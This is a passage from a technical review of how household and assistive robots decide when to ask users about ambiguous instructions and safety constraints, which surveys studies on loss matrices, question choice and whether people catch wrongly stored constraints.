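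| Method | Mean loss: household | Mean loss: other robots | Household instructions queried | Clear household instructions executed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CATWAY | 0.28 | 0.05 | 29% | 72% |
| Conformal rule adapted from KnowNo | 0.40 | 0.05 | 19% | 86% |
| Model chooses, with the costs in its prompt | 0.57 | 0.17 | 18% | 91% |
| Model writes a plan directly | 0.82 | 0.36 | 17% | 90% |
| Model chooses, without the costs | 0.83 | 0.31 | 23% | 92% |

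CATWAY executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions with any of the models, even when a scripted user replied, "Yes, exactly as I said. Go ahead." But the other methods rarely executed them either. The worst, the models that had the costs in their prompt, did so in five out of 852 decisions, and that difference could be chance. CATWAY did better mostly in the other conditions. The drawback was that the robot failed to act at once on 28% of clear household instructions. On the two other robots, CATWAY did no better than the rule adapted from KnowNo.

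All of these decisions were tested in text, without a moving robot. A script supplied the users' replies, and one person checked the labels. Derner also defined the 120 variants and the rule for selecting CATWAY from them after seeing test results, so CATWAY's lead may be somewhat smaller on fresh data. Larger models might need less help with the decision. The test items were all instructions to do something, rather than lasting limits on how the robot moves.

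### When the answer may be wrong

A question is worth less if the person might answer it badly. Pathak and Krishna (2026) account for this in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* Their simulated robot arm has failed at a task and can either act on its own diagnosis or ask a person what went wrong. The right repair adds 1 to the total penalty, a wrong repair adds 10, and a question adds 3. The person's answers are scripted to be right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% and wrong 5%.

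If the robot's diagnosis is right 40% of the time, the average penalty is 7.0 for acting and 5.4 for asking, so the robot should ask. If the diagnosis is right 80% of the time, the averages are 3.0 for acting and 4.8 for asking, so it should act. The averages are equal at about 59%. If the penalty for the question itself is only 1, the robot should ask unless its diagnosis is right more than 82% of the time. If that penalty is 10, it should never ask.

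This calculation assumes that the person has no tendency to agree with the robot. If users often approve a wrong read-back, a designer who assumes that 80% of answers are useful will overestimate the value of a confirmation prompt.

### Leaving the decision to the language model

Letting the language model decide when to ask would be simpler. In Derner's household tests, stating the costs in the prompt cut the mean loss from 0.83 to 0.57, with one model call per decision instead of CATWAY's eleven. Outside the household set, this prompt's results did not differ significantly from CATWAY's for four of the six model set-ups. The prompt may be good enough for a model that follows stated costs reliably.

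Pathak and Krishna tested six open vision-language models with 7 to 16 billion parameters and found that they asked just as often when the penalty for asking rose fourfold. The models' stated confidence did not predict whether they were right. The order of the answer options mattered more. In three of six combinations of model and failure type, the model chose "cannot be determined" in at least 78% of cases when it was last in the list, but in at most 6% when it was first.

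He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, found that the prompting method also changes how often a robot asks. In their simulated homes, a robot helped the same person or several people over a number of days, and could ask about the person's goal or about the specific help needed. The researchers tried five prompting methods with the same underlying model and the same information:

- A prompt with two examples, one where the robot should ask and one where it should not, led to the most questions. The robot's help was accurate, but largely because it asked so much.
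- A plain prompt without examples also led to frequent questions, with less accuracy to show for them.
- A prompt that compared several lines of reasoning gave unstable results, often with few questions early on and more later.
- Two prompts that had the model work through sub-questions or reason about its uncertainty led to few questions for long stretches, and the robot sometimes acted without information it needed.

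He and colleagues did better by using explicit penalties to train the robot when to ask. In one version, the robot lost a full point for failing to ask when it should have, and a smaller amount for each question. Robots trained with penalties often asked more at first and less as they learned about the person, and they helped accurately without asking the most often.

To compare methods, He and colleagues divide accuracy by one plus the number of questions per step. A robot that is right 80% of the time and asks at every second step scores 0.53, which is lower than the 0.64 for a robot that is right 70% of the time and asks at every tenth step. The score treats every mistake as equally bad, which may be reasonable for fetching household objects but makes it a poor way to judge questions about safety constraints. The simulated people also always gave the right answer.

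### Are the costs arbitrary?

Critics could object that CATWAY only moves the guesswork from the decision to the loss matrix. The matrix treats executing an unsafe instruction as 20 times as bad as asking an unnecessary question, but nobody measured that ratio, and Derner describes the numbers as preferences.

Derner recalculated the results with ten other sets of penalties, including values from 5 to 100 for executing an unsafe instruction and from half to three times the original penalty for asking a question. CATWAY still had a lower loss than the three ways of using the model directly in at least 17 of 18 household comparisons and 15 of 18 for the other robots. The exception was an outside benchmark of smart-home navigation instructions, where halving the penalty for questions left CATWAY with a lower loss in only 8 of 18 comparisons. The prompt that stated the penalties did better there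 on average.

So changing the penalties mostly preserves the ranking of the methods, but it may change individual decisions. The table below applies different penalties for an unsafe execution to the two laundry instructions.

| Cost of executing an unsafe instruction | Certainty needed to execute when the alternative is "unsafe" | Playroom | Bedroom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | Ask | Execute |
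| 20 | 95% | Ask | Execute |
| 50 | 98% | Ask | Execute |
| 100 | 99% | Ask | Ask |

The decisions are stable over a wide range of penalties for harm, but the penalty for asking matters more here. If that penalty is doubled, asking about the playroom has an expected loss of 1.80, slightly more than the 1.75 for executing, so the robot drives in despite a 5% chance that doing so is unsafe. A designer who raises the penalty to spare the user questions should check whether the robot still asks in cases like this one.

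A confidence threshold implies a judgment about how bad each kind of error is, even if nobody states it. A robot that acts whenever it is at least 80% sure is making the best choice only if a mistake is four times as bad as an unnecessary question. A loss matrix at least makes that ratio visible, so other people can argue about it.

Designers can estimate some of the penalties from data. *Ask When It Pays* (2026), which studies robots searching for a particular object, assigns each type of question a penalty based on an estimate of how much uncertainty its answer removes. Someone has to judge how large the penalty for trapping a toddler's fingers should be, and Derner leaves consulting the robots' operators to future work.

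### When the uncertain item is a constraint

Applying CATWAY's loss matrix unchanged to constraints would be dangerous. Refusing an unsafe or infeasible instruction incurs no loss because the robot stays put, but a robot that refuses a constraint keeps moving without the limit. Even asking is risky, because the robot may be rolling towards the gate while it waits for the answer. It needs a safe way to wait, such as stopping or enforcing the widest plausible reading of the constraint.

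For an instruction like "stay away from the baby gate", the robot also needs to estimate how likely each possible object, margin and scope is, and how bad it would be to choose the wrong one. An overall probability that the instruction is clear doesn't provide this information.

If a parent mentions "the baby gate" and the house has one at the playroom and another at the stairs, the robot can ask which one is meant and avoid both until somebody answers. Waiting matters little if the robot has no work upstairs, but it is a serious problem if its charger is there. Before asking, the robot should check the evidence it already has. Pathak and Krishna found that force readings from the arm correctly identified why an object had slipped in 99% of cases, compared with 55% for the best method using camera images, so asking a person would often have been unnecessary. Likewise, a robot with a complete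 map that shows only one baby gate does not need to ask which gate the parent means.

**The margin.** Take the 1.2 m hallway, where the robot can pass with a margin of 0.5 m but not with 0.8 m. Suppose that a margin too small for the parent's wishes costs 20, failing to deliver the laundry for no reason costs 4, and a question costs 1. If q is the probability that the parent wants 0.8 m, the expected losses are:

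enforce 0.5 m: 20q

enforce 0.8 m: 4(1 − q)

ask: 1

Asking is the best choice when q is between 5% and 75%. In a hallway 2 m wide, the robot could keep 0.8 m away and still get past, so the wider margin would have almost no downside and the robot should use it without asking. Whether the robot should ask about a sentence can therefore depend on the house as well as the wording.

It also matters whether the user can fix a mistake afterwards. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) presents a method that asks only when the expected benefit of the answer outweighs the burden of asking. In household planning tasks, it satisfied users' preferences 13–15% better than a model trained to ask, while asking a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct the assistant after it acted, the method's calculation sometimes favored acting first.

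The robot can rely on the parent to correct a safety margin only when the margin is too wide, because the parent may not notice one that is too narrow in time to correct it. The robot can therefore try the wider margin without asking, but it should ask before settling on the narrower one.

A parent who tells a robot to stay out of the playroom may not say whether the limit applies at night or to guests. The robot can keep the limit in force and ask about its scope only when someone gives it a task that the limit blocks, such as fetching a toy from the playroom. The question is then about a real task, and many questions about scope will never come up. However, the only person there to answer may be the guest who asked for the toy. Derner's definition of "unsafe" includes instructions from people without authority to give them, and the same test should apply to answers. The robot should stay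 out of the playroom until the parent or another authorised person replies.

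## Choosing a question the user can answer

Once a robot has decided to ask which constraint a user means, it can use the user's own words to shorten the list of possibilities, then ask a few easy questions to choose among those left. Researchers have looked for ways to do this because the simpler options have drawbacks. If the robot asks "What do you mean?", the user may not know which details the software is missing. Reading out every constraint the robot can enforce until the user says yes could take dozens of questions.

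### From "the cup was too close" to a constraint

*Asking the Right Questions* (Tabrez, Kawell and Hayes, 2021) presents PARSEC, a method for repairing the behaviour of a robot arm that has learned a task but does it badly. In PARSEC, a constraint is a function that returns true or false for any state of the world. For example, min_distance(cup, laptop, 10) is true when the cup and the laptop are at least 10 cm apart. The robot starts with a set of these functions and a list of the objects and people around it.

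The software arranges all the possible constraints in a tree. General categories such as "objects" and "distance" are at the top. Below them are particular things, such as the cup, and then combinations, such as the cup and the table. Each leaf is a complete constraint, such as above(cup, table). The number of leaves grows quickly with the number of objects. With ten objects, the function "above" alone has 90 leaves. A robot that asked about them in random order would need about 45 questions on average, while one that worked down the tree would need roughly a dozen.

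The robot begins with an open request for an explanation, and suppose the user replies, "The cup was too close." The software compares each word with its dictionary of objects, people and quantities. An exact match gets a value of 1, and other words get a similarity value from WordNet, a database of word meanings. A node with n entries then gets this score:

score = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) + (v₁ × v₂ × … × vₙ) / n

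If "close" counts as a full match for "distance", and the user has not mentioned John, who is sitting at the table, the scores are:

| Node | Score |
|---|---|
| cup | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| cup, distance | 2 + 1/2 = 2.5 |
| cup, John | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| cup, John, distance | 2 + 0 = 2 |

The second term is zero if the user left out any of the node's entries, so the robot doesn't start by guessing about John. It first asks whether the problem involves the cup and a distance. If the user says no, it tries the node with the next-highest score. If the user says yes, it goes down a level and asks whether John is also involved, and then whether the cup should stay a minimum distance from John. That constraint is a leaf, so PARSEC only has the number of centimetres left to fill in. The robot then checks whether it can plan the task under the new constraint, and asks for another explanation if it can't.

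Scoring words one at a time gives the cup and the plate the same score in "The cup was fine but the plate was too close", and the user has to correct the mistake with a "no". With a current language model, which would process the whole sentence, the robot would probably ask about the plate first. The tree would still be useful, because it limits the questions to constraints the robot can enforce.

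### How many questions PARSEC saves

Tabrez and colleagues tested PARSEC on three tasks with a Sawyer robot arm. The arm spilled a cup while handing it over, poured in the wrong place because someone had moved the container, and passed too close to a person while clearing a table. People watched videos of each task done badly and done properly, and wrote one sentence telling the robot what to change. Eighteen of them gave usable answers.

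The researchers ran these sentences through three methods: the full PARSEC, the tree without the word scores, and the word scores without the tree. They repeated each run 100 times with the nodes shuffled, so that a lucky order would not decide the result. PARSEC needed the fewest questions on average in all three tasks. Across the 18 explanations, the difference was statistically significant for the handover and the table but not for the pouring (p = 0.1).

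Vague explanations are the likely reason. The researchers sorted the explanations by quality, and their test statistics imply that only 7 of the 18 were good for the handover, 9 for the table and 4 for the pouring. When only the good explanations were included, the difference was significant in every task. The participants had also just watched the correct behaviour, whereas a parent annoyed by a robot in the hallway would not have seen it.

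The paper describes the result as a saving in time, but the researchers measured the number of questions, so one that takes the user half a minute of thought counts the same as one that takes a second. The 18 people never answered any of the yes-or-no questions. The researchers counted how many each method would need to reach the right constraint, assuming every answer was correct.

### Information gain and ease of answering

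Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, take the difficulty of a question into account. Their robot hears a request such as "bring me a drink" when several drinks are in view. A VLM lists each drink's colour, size, shape, text, material and illustrations, and the software calculates how much a question about each attribute would reduce the uncertainty:

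information gain = uncertainty before the question − average uncertainty after the answer

A robot can compare questions by how much it expects each answer to reduce its uncertainty, which is measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty between two equally likely candidates, so four equally likely drinks make two bits. Suppose two of the drinks are red, one is blue and one is green. If the robot asks about colour, half the time the answer will be "red", which leaves one bit, and otherwise the answer identifies the drink. The average remaining uncertainty is half a bit, so asking about colour gains 1.5 bits. If all four drinks are the same size, asking about size gains nothing. A robot in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) chooses questions about a person's goals in a similar way.

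Attributes often tie for the highest gain, and Terashima and colleagues then choose the one people remember best. To measure this, they had 1,200 people look at a picture of an object, close it, and rank the object's attributes by how memorable and useful they were. Text came first for books, drinks and treats, colour for cups and trash cans, and shape for stuffed toys. Size came last for every kind of object.

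The researchers then compared three ways of using Gemini 3.0 Pro to write the question for 120 scenes photographed on a university campus. Crowdworkers answered the questions and ranked them by how easy they were to answer.

| Method | Right object identified | Average rank for ease (1 is best, 3 is worst) |
|---|---|---|
| VLM writes any question it likes | 79.4% | 2.67 |
| VLM chooses one attribute to ask about | 73.7% | 1.97 |
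| Information gain, with ties broken by memorability | 88.5% | 1.36 |

Part of this improvement may come from the wording. For one shelf of books, the second and third methods both asked about colour, but only the third listed the choices ("the red, orange or white one?"). The test was also fairly easy, because the crowdworkers could see the picture and the researchers picked scenes that one good question could settle.

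### Eight possible constraints for the baby gate

Terashima and colleagues' method uses ease of answering only to break ties in information gain, so it always picks a hard question over an easy one if the hard one gains slightly more information. This may do little harm with drinks, where people can see most of the attributes. For a safety constraint, the question with the highest information gain may be one the user has no basis for answering.

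Suppose the house has a white baby gate at the playroom and a wooden one at the stairs, and the software has four candidate margins: 0.4, 0.5, 0.65 and 0.8 m. That makes eight possible constraints. If they are equally likely, the uncertainty is three bits, and three yes-or-no questions will identify the right constraint if each splits the remaining candidates in half (8 → 4 → 2 → 1). The user can answer one question about which gate is meant and two about the margin.

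The robot could also offer all four margins at once. If parents always answered correctly, this question would yield two bits and the question about the gate only one, so a robot that maximises information gain would ask about the margin first. But few parents can picture the difference between 0.5 and 0.65 m. Suppose they pick the margin they want 40% of the time and otherwise one of the other three at random, while 95% of them name the right gate.

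| Question | Gain with perfect answers | Gain with realistic answers |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these four margins? | 2 bits | 0.08 bits |
| The white gate? | 1 bit | 0.71 bits |

The answer about the margin is now almost useless. Parents would have to choose the right margin about 72% of the time for that question to be as useful as the one about the gate. The accuracy figures are invented, but a designer could measure the real ones by asking a few dozen people each question twice, a week apart, and counting how often their answers agree.

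Some users can't answer a question until they have seen the options. *Beyond expert users* (2026) describes a shopping study in which participants could either answer a direct question about each feature of a sweater or indicate that they needed to see or learn something first. Distance from a gate is probably also something people need to see before they can answer.

### Open questions, yes-or-no questions and short lists

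People seem to favour yes-or-no questions when they are the learners. Cakmak and Thomaz (2012), in *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions*, showed 12 people videos of unfamiliar tasks and let them ask whatever they wanted before trying the tasks themselves. Of their questions, 81% were yes-or-no, and 82% were about some general feature of the task, such as whether the top layer of a stack had to be green.

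In a second experiment, 18 people taught a humanoid robot called Simon to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour a soft drink. Simon asked three kinds of scripted questions.

| Kind of question | Example | Rated smartest by | Average time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a feature | "Can I pour at different heights?" | 13 people | 7.2 s |
| About a movement Simon performs | "Can I pour cereal like this?" | 3 people | 3.3 s |
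| Request for a demonstration | "Can you show me how to add salt from here?" | 2 people | 24.1 s |

The time for feature questions falls to 4.1 seconds when excluding the few people who needed to hear the question again. Ten people found it easiest to judge a movement, though the differences in ease were not statistically significant. Each kind of question was paired with only one skill, so the skill may account for some of the difference.

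*ProCompNav* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared yes-or-no questions with open ones for a robot looking for a particular piece of furniture. All 20 participants preferred the yes-or-no questions, which took a median of 2.69 seconds to answer, compared with 9.25 seconds for the open ones. The comparison was a little unfair, because each person answered 27 open questions and only 13 yes-or-no ones.

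A yes-or-no question is efficient only if the robot chooses it well. In simulation, Kwon and colleagues had a language model ask yes-or-no questions without information about the furniture the robot had found, and it reached the limit of four questions in 56% of searches. When the software first compared the candidates and asked about something that only some of them had, it reached the limit in 2% of searches.

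Wrong answers are a bigger problem with yes-or-no questions, because a mistaken "no" removes the right candidate and Kwon and colleagues' robot cannot restore it. When they reversed a fifth of the simulated user's answers, the success rate fell from 23.7% to 17.1%. When they replaced a fifth of the answers with "I don't know", it fell only to 21.2%. The rates are low mainly because the robot often failed to find the right piece of furniture. A robot asking about safety constraints should therefore accept "I don't know". It should also accept "it depends", which one of Cakmak and Thomaz's participants wanted to say about pouring heights.

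A short list of options saves the user from inventing an answer, and three short options are probably acceptable. Williams and Scheutz (2017), in *Resolution of Referential Ambiguity in Human-Robot Dialogue Using Dempster-Shafer Theoretic Pragmatics*, had 30 people imagine asking a robot to pick up a mug when several were on the table. With two mugs, 70% wanted the robot to name both. With three, only 20% wanted it to name all three, and the rest preferred "Which mug would you like?" Terashima and colleagues' crowdworkers, however, ranked questions that often listed three or four options best for ease. Their rankings are probably the better guide because they had answered the questions, whereas Williams and Scheutz asked only which wording people would prefer.

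When Marge and Rudnicky (2015), in *Miscommunication Recovery in Physically Situated Dialogue*, collected people's own ways of handling ambiguous requests to a robot, people tended to mention visual details. In Williams and Scheutz's study, 80% preferred "Would you like the red mug or the green mug?" to "Do you mean the red mug or the green mug?", because the first wording shows that the robot has understood the goal. For the same reason, "Should I stay away from the white gate or the wooden one?" is better than "Do you mean the white gate or the wooden one?" It also lets the parent notice if the robot has misheard "stay away" as "stay".

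### What a suggested answer does

Any option the robot mentions can influence the reply. Psychologists call this anchoring. *Anchor-proofness in Voting* (2026) describes it as early information becoming a reference point for later judgments. A parent who hears "Is half a metre enough?" may settle on something near half a metre, even if they would otherwise have pointed to a spot twice as far away. Asking "Half a metre, right?" can add to the pressure by inviting agreement. Cakmak and Thomaz observed that people ended questions with "right?" when they strongly expected a "yes".

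If the robot has to suggest a distance, it should start with the widest one it considers plausible. If the suggestion influences the parent's answer, the margin will then be too wide, which the parent can still correct.

The robot can also show a distance instead of stating it. The robot Simon turned the bottle in its hand to ask about an angle that would have been awkward to describe. A mobile robot can stop in front of the gate while the parent watches and ask, "May I come closer than this?"

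Answering questions may also make people less careful afterwards. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), people accepted 52% of a text assistant's faulty recommendations unchanged after it had asked them two short questions, compared with 39% when it had asked none.

### Three questions about the baby gate

The parent has said "stay away from the baby gate", and the robot doesn't know which gate, how far away to stay, or what to do when the gate is open. It should ask in this order:

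| Question | What the robot does until it has an answer |
|---|---|
| "Should I stay away from the white gate by the playroom or the wooden one by the stairs?" | Avoids both gates |
| "If I stay this far away, I can't get past with the laundry. May I come closer?" | Keeps 0.8 m away and leaves the laundry undelivered |
| "May I go through the gate when it's open?" | Stays out |

The question about the gate comes first because the parent can answer it at once and the other two depend on the answer. If the parent means the wooden gate and the landing there is wide, the robot doesn't need to ask about the distance. The meaning of an open gate also depends on which gate it is, since one leads to a toddler and the other to a flight of stairs. A mistake about the gate is the worst of the three because keeping the right distance from the wrong gate doesn't protect the child.

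The question about distance comes second because the delivery can't proceed without an answer. The question about the open gate concerns scope, so it can wait until a task depends on the answer.

The parent can judge the distance only when the robot is standing at the gate, so asking all three questions at once may not work. In another test by Kwon and colleagues, 14 of the 20 participants preferred to get three questions in a row after a long wait, rather than one at a time with a minute between them, but those questions were all about a picture on a screen.

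The order should change if the robot arrives to find the playroom gate already open and its route leads through the doorway. The robot should then stop and ask whether it may go in, because finishing the job no longer depends on the distance.

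## Whether people catch a wrong constraint

A robot can ask sensible questions and still store the wrong constraint. If the parent approves that constraint when the robot reads it back, the robot will enforce it, and the parent may watch the gate less closely than before.

Researchers can easily measure whether users like a read-back. Measuring whether it helps users find mistakes is harder, because researchers have to know what each user wanted and then show some users a constraint that differs from it.

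### What a read-back can show

The robot can show the forbidden area with a sentence, the stored record, a shaded floor map or a preview of its path. It can also use augmented reality (AR), which adds computer graphics to a live view of the room through a phone, tablet or headset.

A sentence can include a condition such as "until she's asleep", which is hard to draw. But the parent has to picture a distance such as half a metre from the words, while an AR line on the floor shows where the robot would stop.

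### Boundaries drawn on the floor

*Virtual Borders* (Sprute, Tönnies and König, 2017) presented a tablet app for fencing off part of a room. The user points the tablet at the floor to choose the corners of an area, then at one more spot to show which side of the line is off limits. The app draws the boundary in red over the camera image and turns it green once the robot's map includes it, so the user gets a read-back while stating the constraint.

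Fifteen people with little knowledge of robotics used the app to fence off a carpet measuring 2 m by 1.25 m. They took 40 seconds on average, compared with 112 seconds when they led the robot around the carpet with a laser pointer and 129 seconds when they led it with visual markers. The app's display did not make them noticeably more accurate. The area they marked on the tablet overlapped the true area by 68.5% on average, compared with 66.4% and 65.5% for the two methods without the display. A user who drew the line 16 cm outside the carpet on every side would also get a 68.5% overlap. An error of that size hardly matters for a carpet, but in the hallway by the baby gate it would use up most of the 0.2 m that a 0.5 m margin leaves to spare.

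Some of the error came from the equipment. The researchers had aligned the tablet's coordinates with the robot's map by hand, and a slight rotation in that alignment carried over to the stored boundaries. Users may be unable to see this kind of error, because it cancels out if an app uses the same faulty alignment to draw the stored boundary back on the screen. With a rotation of 5 degrees, a boundary 4 m from the centre of rotation would be 35 cm off in the robot's map but look correct on the tablet. The robot could expose the error by driving to the edge of the forbidden area and stopping there, so that the parent can compare its position with the line on the screen.

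People can also overlook errors shown on a screen. In *Interactive Restriction of a Mobile Robot's Workspace in a Smart Home Environment*, Sprute, Tönnies and König (2019) had 15 people draw boundaries on the floor with a laser pointer. Each person drew the same three boundaries with two systems. One relied on the robot's own camera and gave feedback through beeps and coloured lights. The other, newer system added cameras around the room and a 22-inch screen showing the map and the boundary.

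People rated the newer system's feedback at 4.33 out of 5, compared with 3.07 for the older one, yet four of 45 attempts failed with each system. In all eight failures, the user drew the line without trouble but made a mistake marking which side was off limits. Some of them noticed the mistake themselves, but only after the experiment. At the baby gate, the same mistake would bar the robot from the hallway and leave the playroom open.

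Eight failures are too few to show that the screen made no difference, the two systems differed in other ways, and the procedure had no separate step for checking the finished boundary. A sentence might still have exposed this mistake better than a map. "I will stay out of the hallway" is obviously wrong, but a user looking at a shaded floor plan has to work out which part is the hallway and what the shading means.

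### Previews of the robot's path

*ARC-LfD*, by Luebbers, Brooks and colleagues, presents a system that displays constraints together with a preview of the robot's motion. The user looks through an AR headset at a robot arm that has learned a task. A minimum height appears as a flat plane in the air, and a required position as a cylinder. The headset also displays copies of the robot's hand along the planned path, with any that break a constraint coloured red. The user can adjust a constraint and check the new path repeatedly before letting the arm move.

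The researchers tried the system on three tasks, such as lifting an object over a new obstacle. Each task took about 120 seconds, from viewing the path to approving it. A member of the research team acted as the user, so the trials don't test whether other people would notice an error. The red colouring wouldn't help them notice a wrong constraint, because it marks positions that break the stored constraint, and a path that obeys a wrong constraint will look fine.

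A preview also shows only one of the paths a constraint allows. Suppose the robot has wrongly stored a margin of 10 cm for the baby gate. In the preview, it may drive along the far wall because nothing makes it go closer to the gate, so the parent will see a safe trip. The error would show up later, when a box left by the far wall made the robot pass close to the gate. A more useful preview would show the closest approach the constraint permits, with the robot 10 cm from the bars.

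In *Effects of Interfaces on Human-Robot Trust* (2021), 30 people at a college worked with no-go zones for a mobile robot. Depending on the condition, a map showed the zone in red shading, a phone showed it as a virtual fence, or the robot drove around the room for about 12 seconds while avoiding it. Of the participants, 73% preferred the drive, 23% the virtual fence and 3% the map. But the experimenters had told everyone that the robot knew where the zone was and included no deliberately wrong zones, so the preference doesn't show that a drive helps people find errors.

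In the same study, average trust ratings were higher with the drive than with no feedback (4.5 compared with 4.1 out of 5). Yet people who saw the drive tended to place a table with a fragile object farther inside the zone, as if they trusted the robot less. The groups were small, but the result is a reason to watch what users do as well as ask them about trust.

In *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays*, Rosen, Whitney and colleagues (2017) tested how well 32 people could judge whether each of 14 robot arm movements would hit blocks on a table. In one condition, people watched the real arm and pressed a stop button if they expected a collision. In the other two, they saw a preview of the movement, either on a monitor or through a headset that overlaid it on the real table.

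| What people saw | Correct judgments | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|
| The real arm moving | 60% | 0.82 |
| Preview on a monitor | 66% | 0.94 |
| Preview in a headset | 76% | 1.79 |

Sensitivity measures how well people tell bad paths from good ones, whatever their general tendency to say "collision":

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of real collisions that people identified, and the false alarm rate is the share of safe movements that they called collisions. The function z converts each rate to a position on a bell curve. Someone who predicts a collision 80% of the time, whether or not one is coming, has a sensitivity of zero.

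People did significantly better with the headset than in the other two conditions, while the monitor's smaller advantage over watching the real arm could be due to chance. People always watched the real arm first, so some of the later improvement may have come from practice. Even with the headset, about a quarter of the judgments were wrong, and these people's only task was to look for collisions. A parent looking after a toddler would have less attention to give. But a wheeled robot on an open floor is easier to judge than an arm moving among blocks that hide one another.

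### Approving rules that permit a loss

To check a constraint properly, a person has to consider every path it allows. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested how well people do this, using a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding red opponents, who stood still. Participants saw the starting positions and a set of rules for the blue team's movements. The rules were in signal temporal logic, which adds numerical limits and deadlines to linear temporal logic. Participants then chose one of three answers:

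- The rules are valid, because every plan that follows them wins.
- The rules are invalid, because no plan can follow them.
- The rules are invalid, because a plan can follow them and still lose.

Each of the 62 participants judged 30 cases, earning $0.67 for each correct answer, with an extra $25 for the best score. On average, they got 13.6 right, or 45%. Half the cases in the pool were valid, so answering "valid" every time would get 15 right on average.

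The errors showed affirmation bias, the tendency to judge a specification valid whether or not it is. Participants were right more often than wrong when the rules were valid (d = 0.82), but wrong more often than right when the rules permitted a loss (d = −1.12). The effect size d expresses a difference in standard deviations, and researchers usually call a magnitude above 0.8 large.

The pattern is worrying for a safety check because rules that permit a loss are like a margin that is too narrow. The robot can obey either and still do harm. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A parent could similarly accept a wrong constraint after seeing the robot make one safe trip past the gate.

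Participants saw the rules as raw formulas, indented English text or decision trees. The format had no significant effect on accuracy, though people tended to prefer the text. Researchers often assume that people can check rules written in such logics. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed these rules were interpretable, but none included a test of the claim on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

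The format may matter more to people who already follow the logic. *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) reports a survey of 25 people with STEM backgrounds. They understood rules for a block-sorting robot more accurately and quickly when the rules had a hierarchical structure. But the researchers left out responses with low accuracy on the objective questions, which removed the people most likely to approve a wrong rule.

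In Siu and colleagues' study, participants were only slightly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong (d = 0.09). Those more familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking software, tended to score higher, though the correlation was modest (0.28). But the 13 participants who knew formal methods were very confident whether they were right or wrong. If a robot read a constraint back and asked "Are you sure?", a "yes" would therefore be weak evidence that the constraint was correct.

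The 45% figure itself is weak evidence about household constraints. The rules in the game contained 17 to 49 symbols, while "stay away from the baby gate" is a short sentence. Participants had to work out what would win an unfamiliar game, whereas parents know what they want. Real read-backs would also be wrong much less than half the time, so people would have fewer errors to miss but less reason to look for them.

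The affirmation bias is more likely to carry over to people at home. Siu and colleagues reanalysed data from students and researchers with experience in linear temporal logic, who decided whether a sequence of events satisfied a formula. These participants did better overall, but they too had more trouble recognising a mismatch than a match. At home, approving the read-back is also the quickest way to get the robot to resume the laundry.

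As a remedy, Siu and colleagues propose showing people several specifications and asking which one is valid. The robot could project two lines on the floor, one 0.5 m from the gate and one 0.8 m away, and ask, "Which of these should I stay behind, or neither?" The parent can't answer with an automatic "yes", and "neither" lets them reject both lines. Siu and colleagues also suggest showing examples of the behaviour alongside the rule. The most useful example is probably the worst behaviour that the rule permits, given how people seem to check.

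### When the robot ignores the user

Parents can catch a remaining error by watching the robot only if the error is visible, as a study of physical assistance shows. *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents BRIDGE, a system that lets people adjust a robot's movements by speaking to it. When a user gives an instruction such as "Go slower near my arm", a language model changes the planned position, speed or force and produces a one-sentence read-back. If the instruction is unclear, the robot asks a question instead. The robot pauses for an average of 1.7 seconds, then continues with the new movement without waiting for approval.

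Eighteen adults aged 74 to 90 tried BRIDGE in three tasks. They directed the robot to scratch a marked spot on their forearm, adjusted how fast it fed them applesauce, and adjusted how hard it wiped their arm with a cloth. Each person did every task under three conditions:

- The robot changed its movement and gave spoken feedback.
- The robot changed its movement but said nothing.
- The robot paused as if it had listened, then continued exactly as before.

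With spoken feedback, the robot asked clarifying questions after 17% of utterances. All 18 participants preferred this version to the silent one. They rated it as more interactive, were more confident that it had understood them, and found it easier to tell what had changed. But their ratings of task success and of how much control they had did not differ significantly. The robot's recorded movements also changed as requested with both versions, so the silent version left little room for improvement.

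The third condition shows what people notice when a robot ignores them. In the scratching task, where participants could see and feel that the robot was scratching the wrong place, at least three quarters rated their success at 2 or lower on a 7-point scale. In the wiping task, at least three quarters rated it at 5 or higher, and the ratings did not differ significantly from those for the version that obeyed.

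The researchers hadn't set a target pressure for the wiping, so some people may have been happy with the original pressure. That can't explain why participants also reported feeling pressure changes that they had asked for but the robot hadn't made. Some also reported changes in feeding speed that hadn't happened. Wang and colleagues link this to the illusion of control, in which people believe their own actions caused what happens next.

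A safety margin can resemble either task. If the parent says "don't go into the playroom" and the robot goes in, the mistake is as obvious as scratching the wrong spot. But the parent might well believe the robot obeyed "give it a bit more room" when it still passes at 50 cm instead of 60 cm. Parents might make this mistake at a quite different rate from the participants, who were older than most parents of toddlers, were nearly all new to robots, and judged pressure on their skin rather than distance across a room.

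Incorrect spoken feedback might make this worse. In BRIDGE, the language model generates the read-back together with the change, and the study did not test a confident read-back paired with an unchanged movement. A robot that says "I'll leave more room" and then doesn't could be more convincing than a silent one. The robot could reduce this risk by reporting a measurement after the trip: "I passed 50 centimetres from the gate, the same as last time."

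### Satisfied users

Many studies of robots that follow spoken preferences ask participants whether the robot did what they wanted. In *Text2Interaction* (Thumm, Agia and colleagues, 2024), a robot arm handed people a screwdriver. A language model turned the request into a plan, settings for a safety controller, and code that scores how well a movement suits the person. Of the 18 participants, 83% agreed that the system integrated their preferences into the robot's plan, and 94% preferred it to a version that ignored how they wanted the robot to move.

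These figures measure agreement, but the study planted no errors, so it can't show how many people would also have agreed if the robot had misread their request. The 94% came from a handover that followed an instruction the researchers had written in advance. When the robot followed each participant's own instruction, 67% preferred the result to the prewritten version. The other third may have received a faulty version of their request or liked both versions equally.

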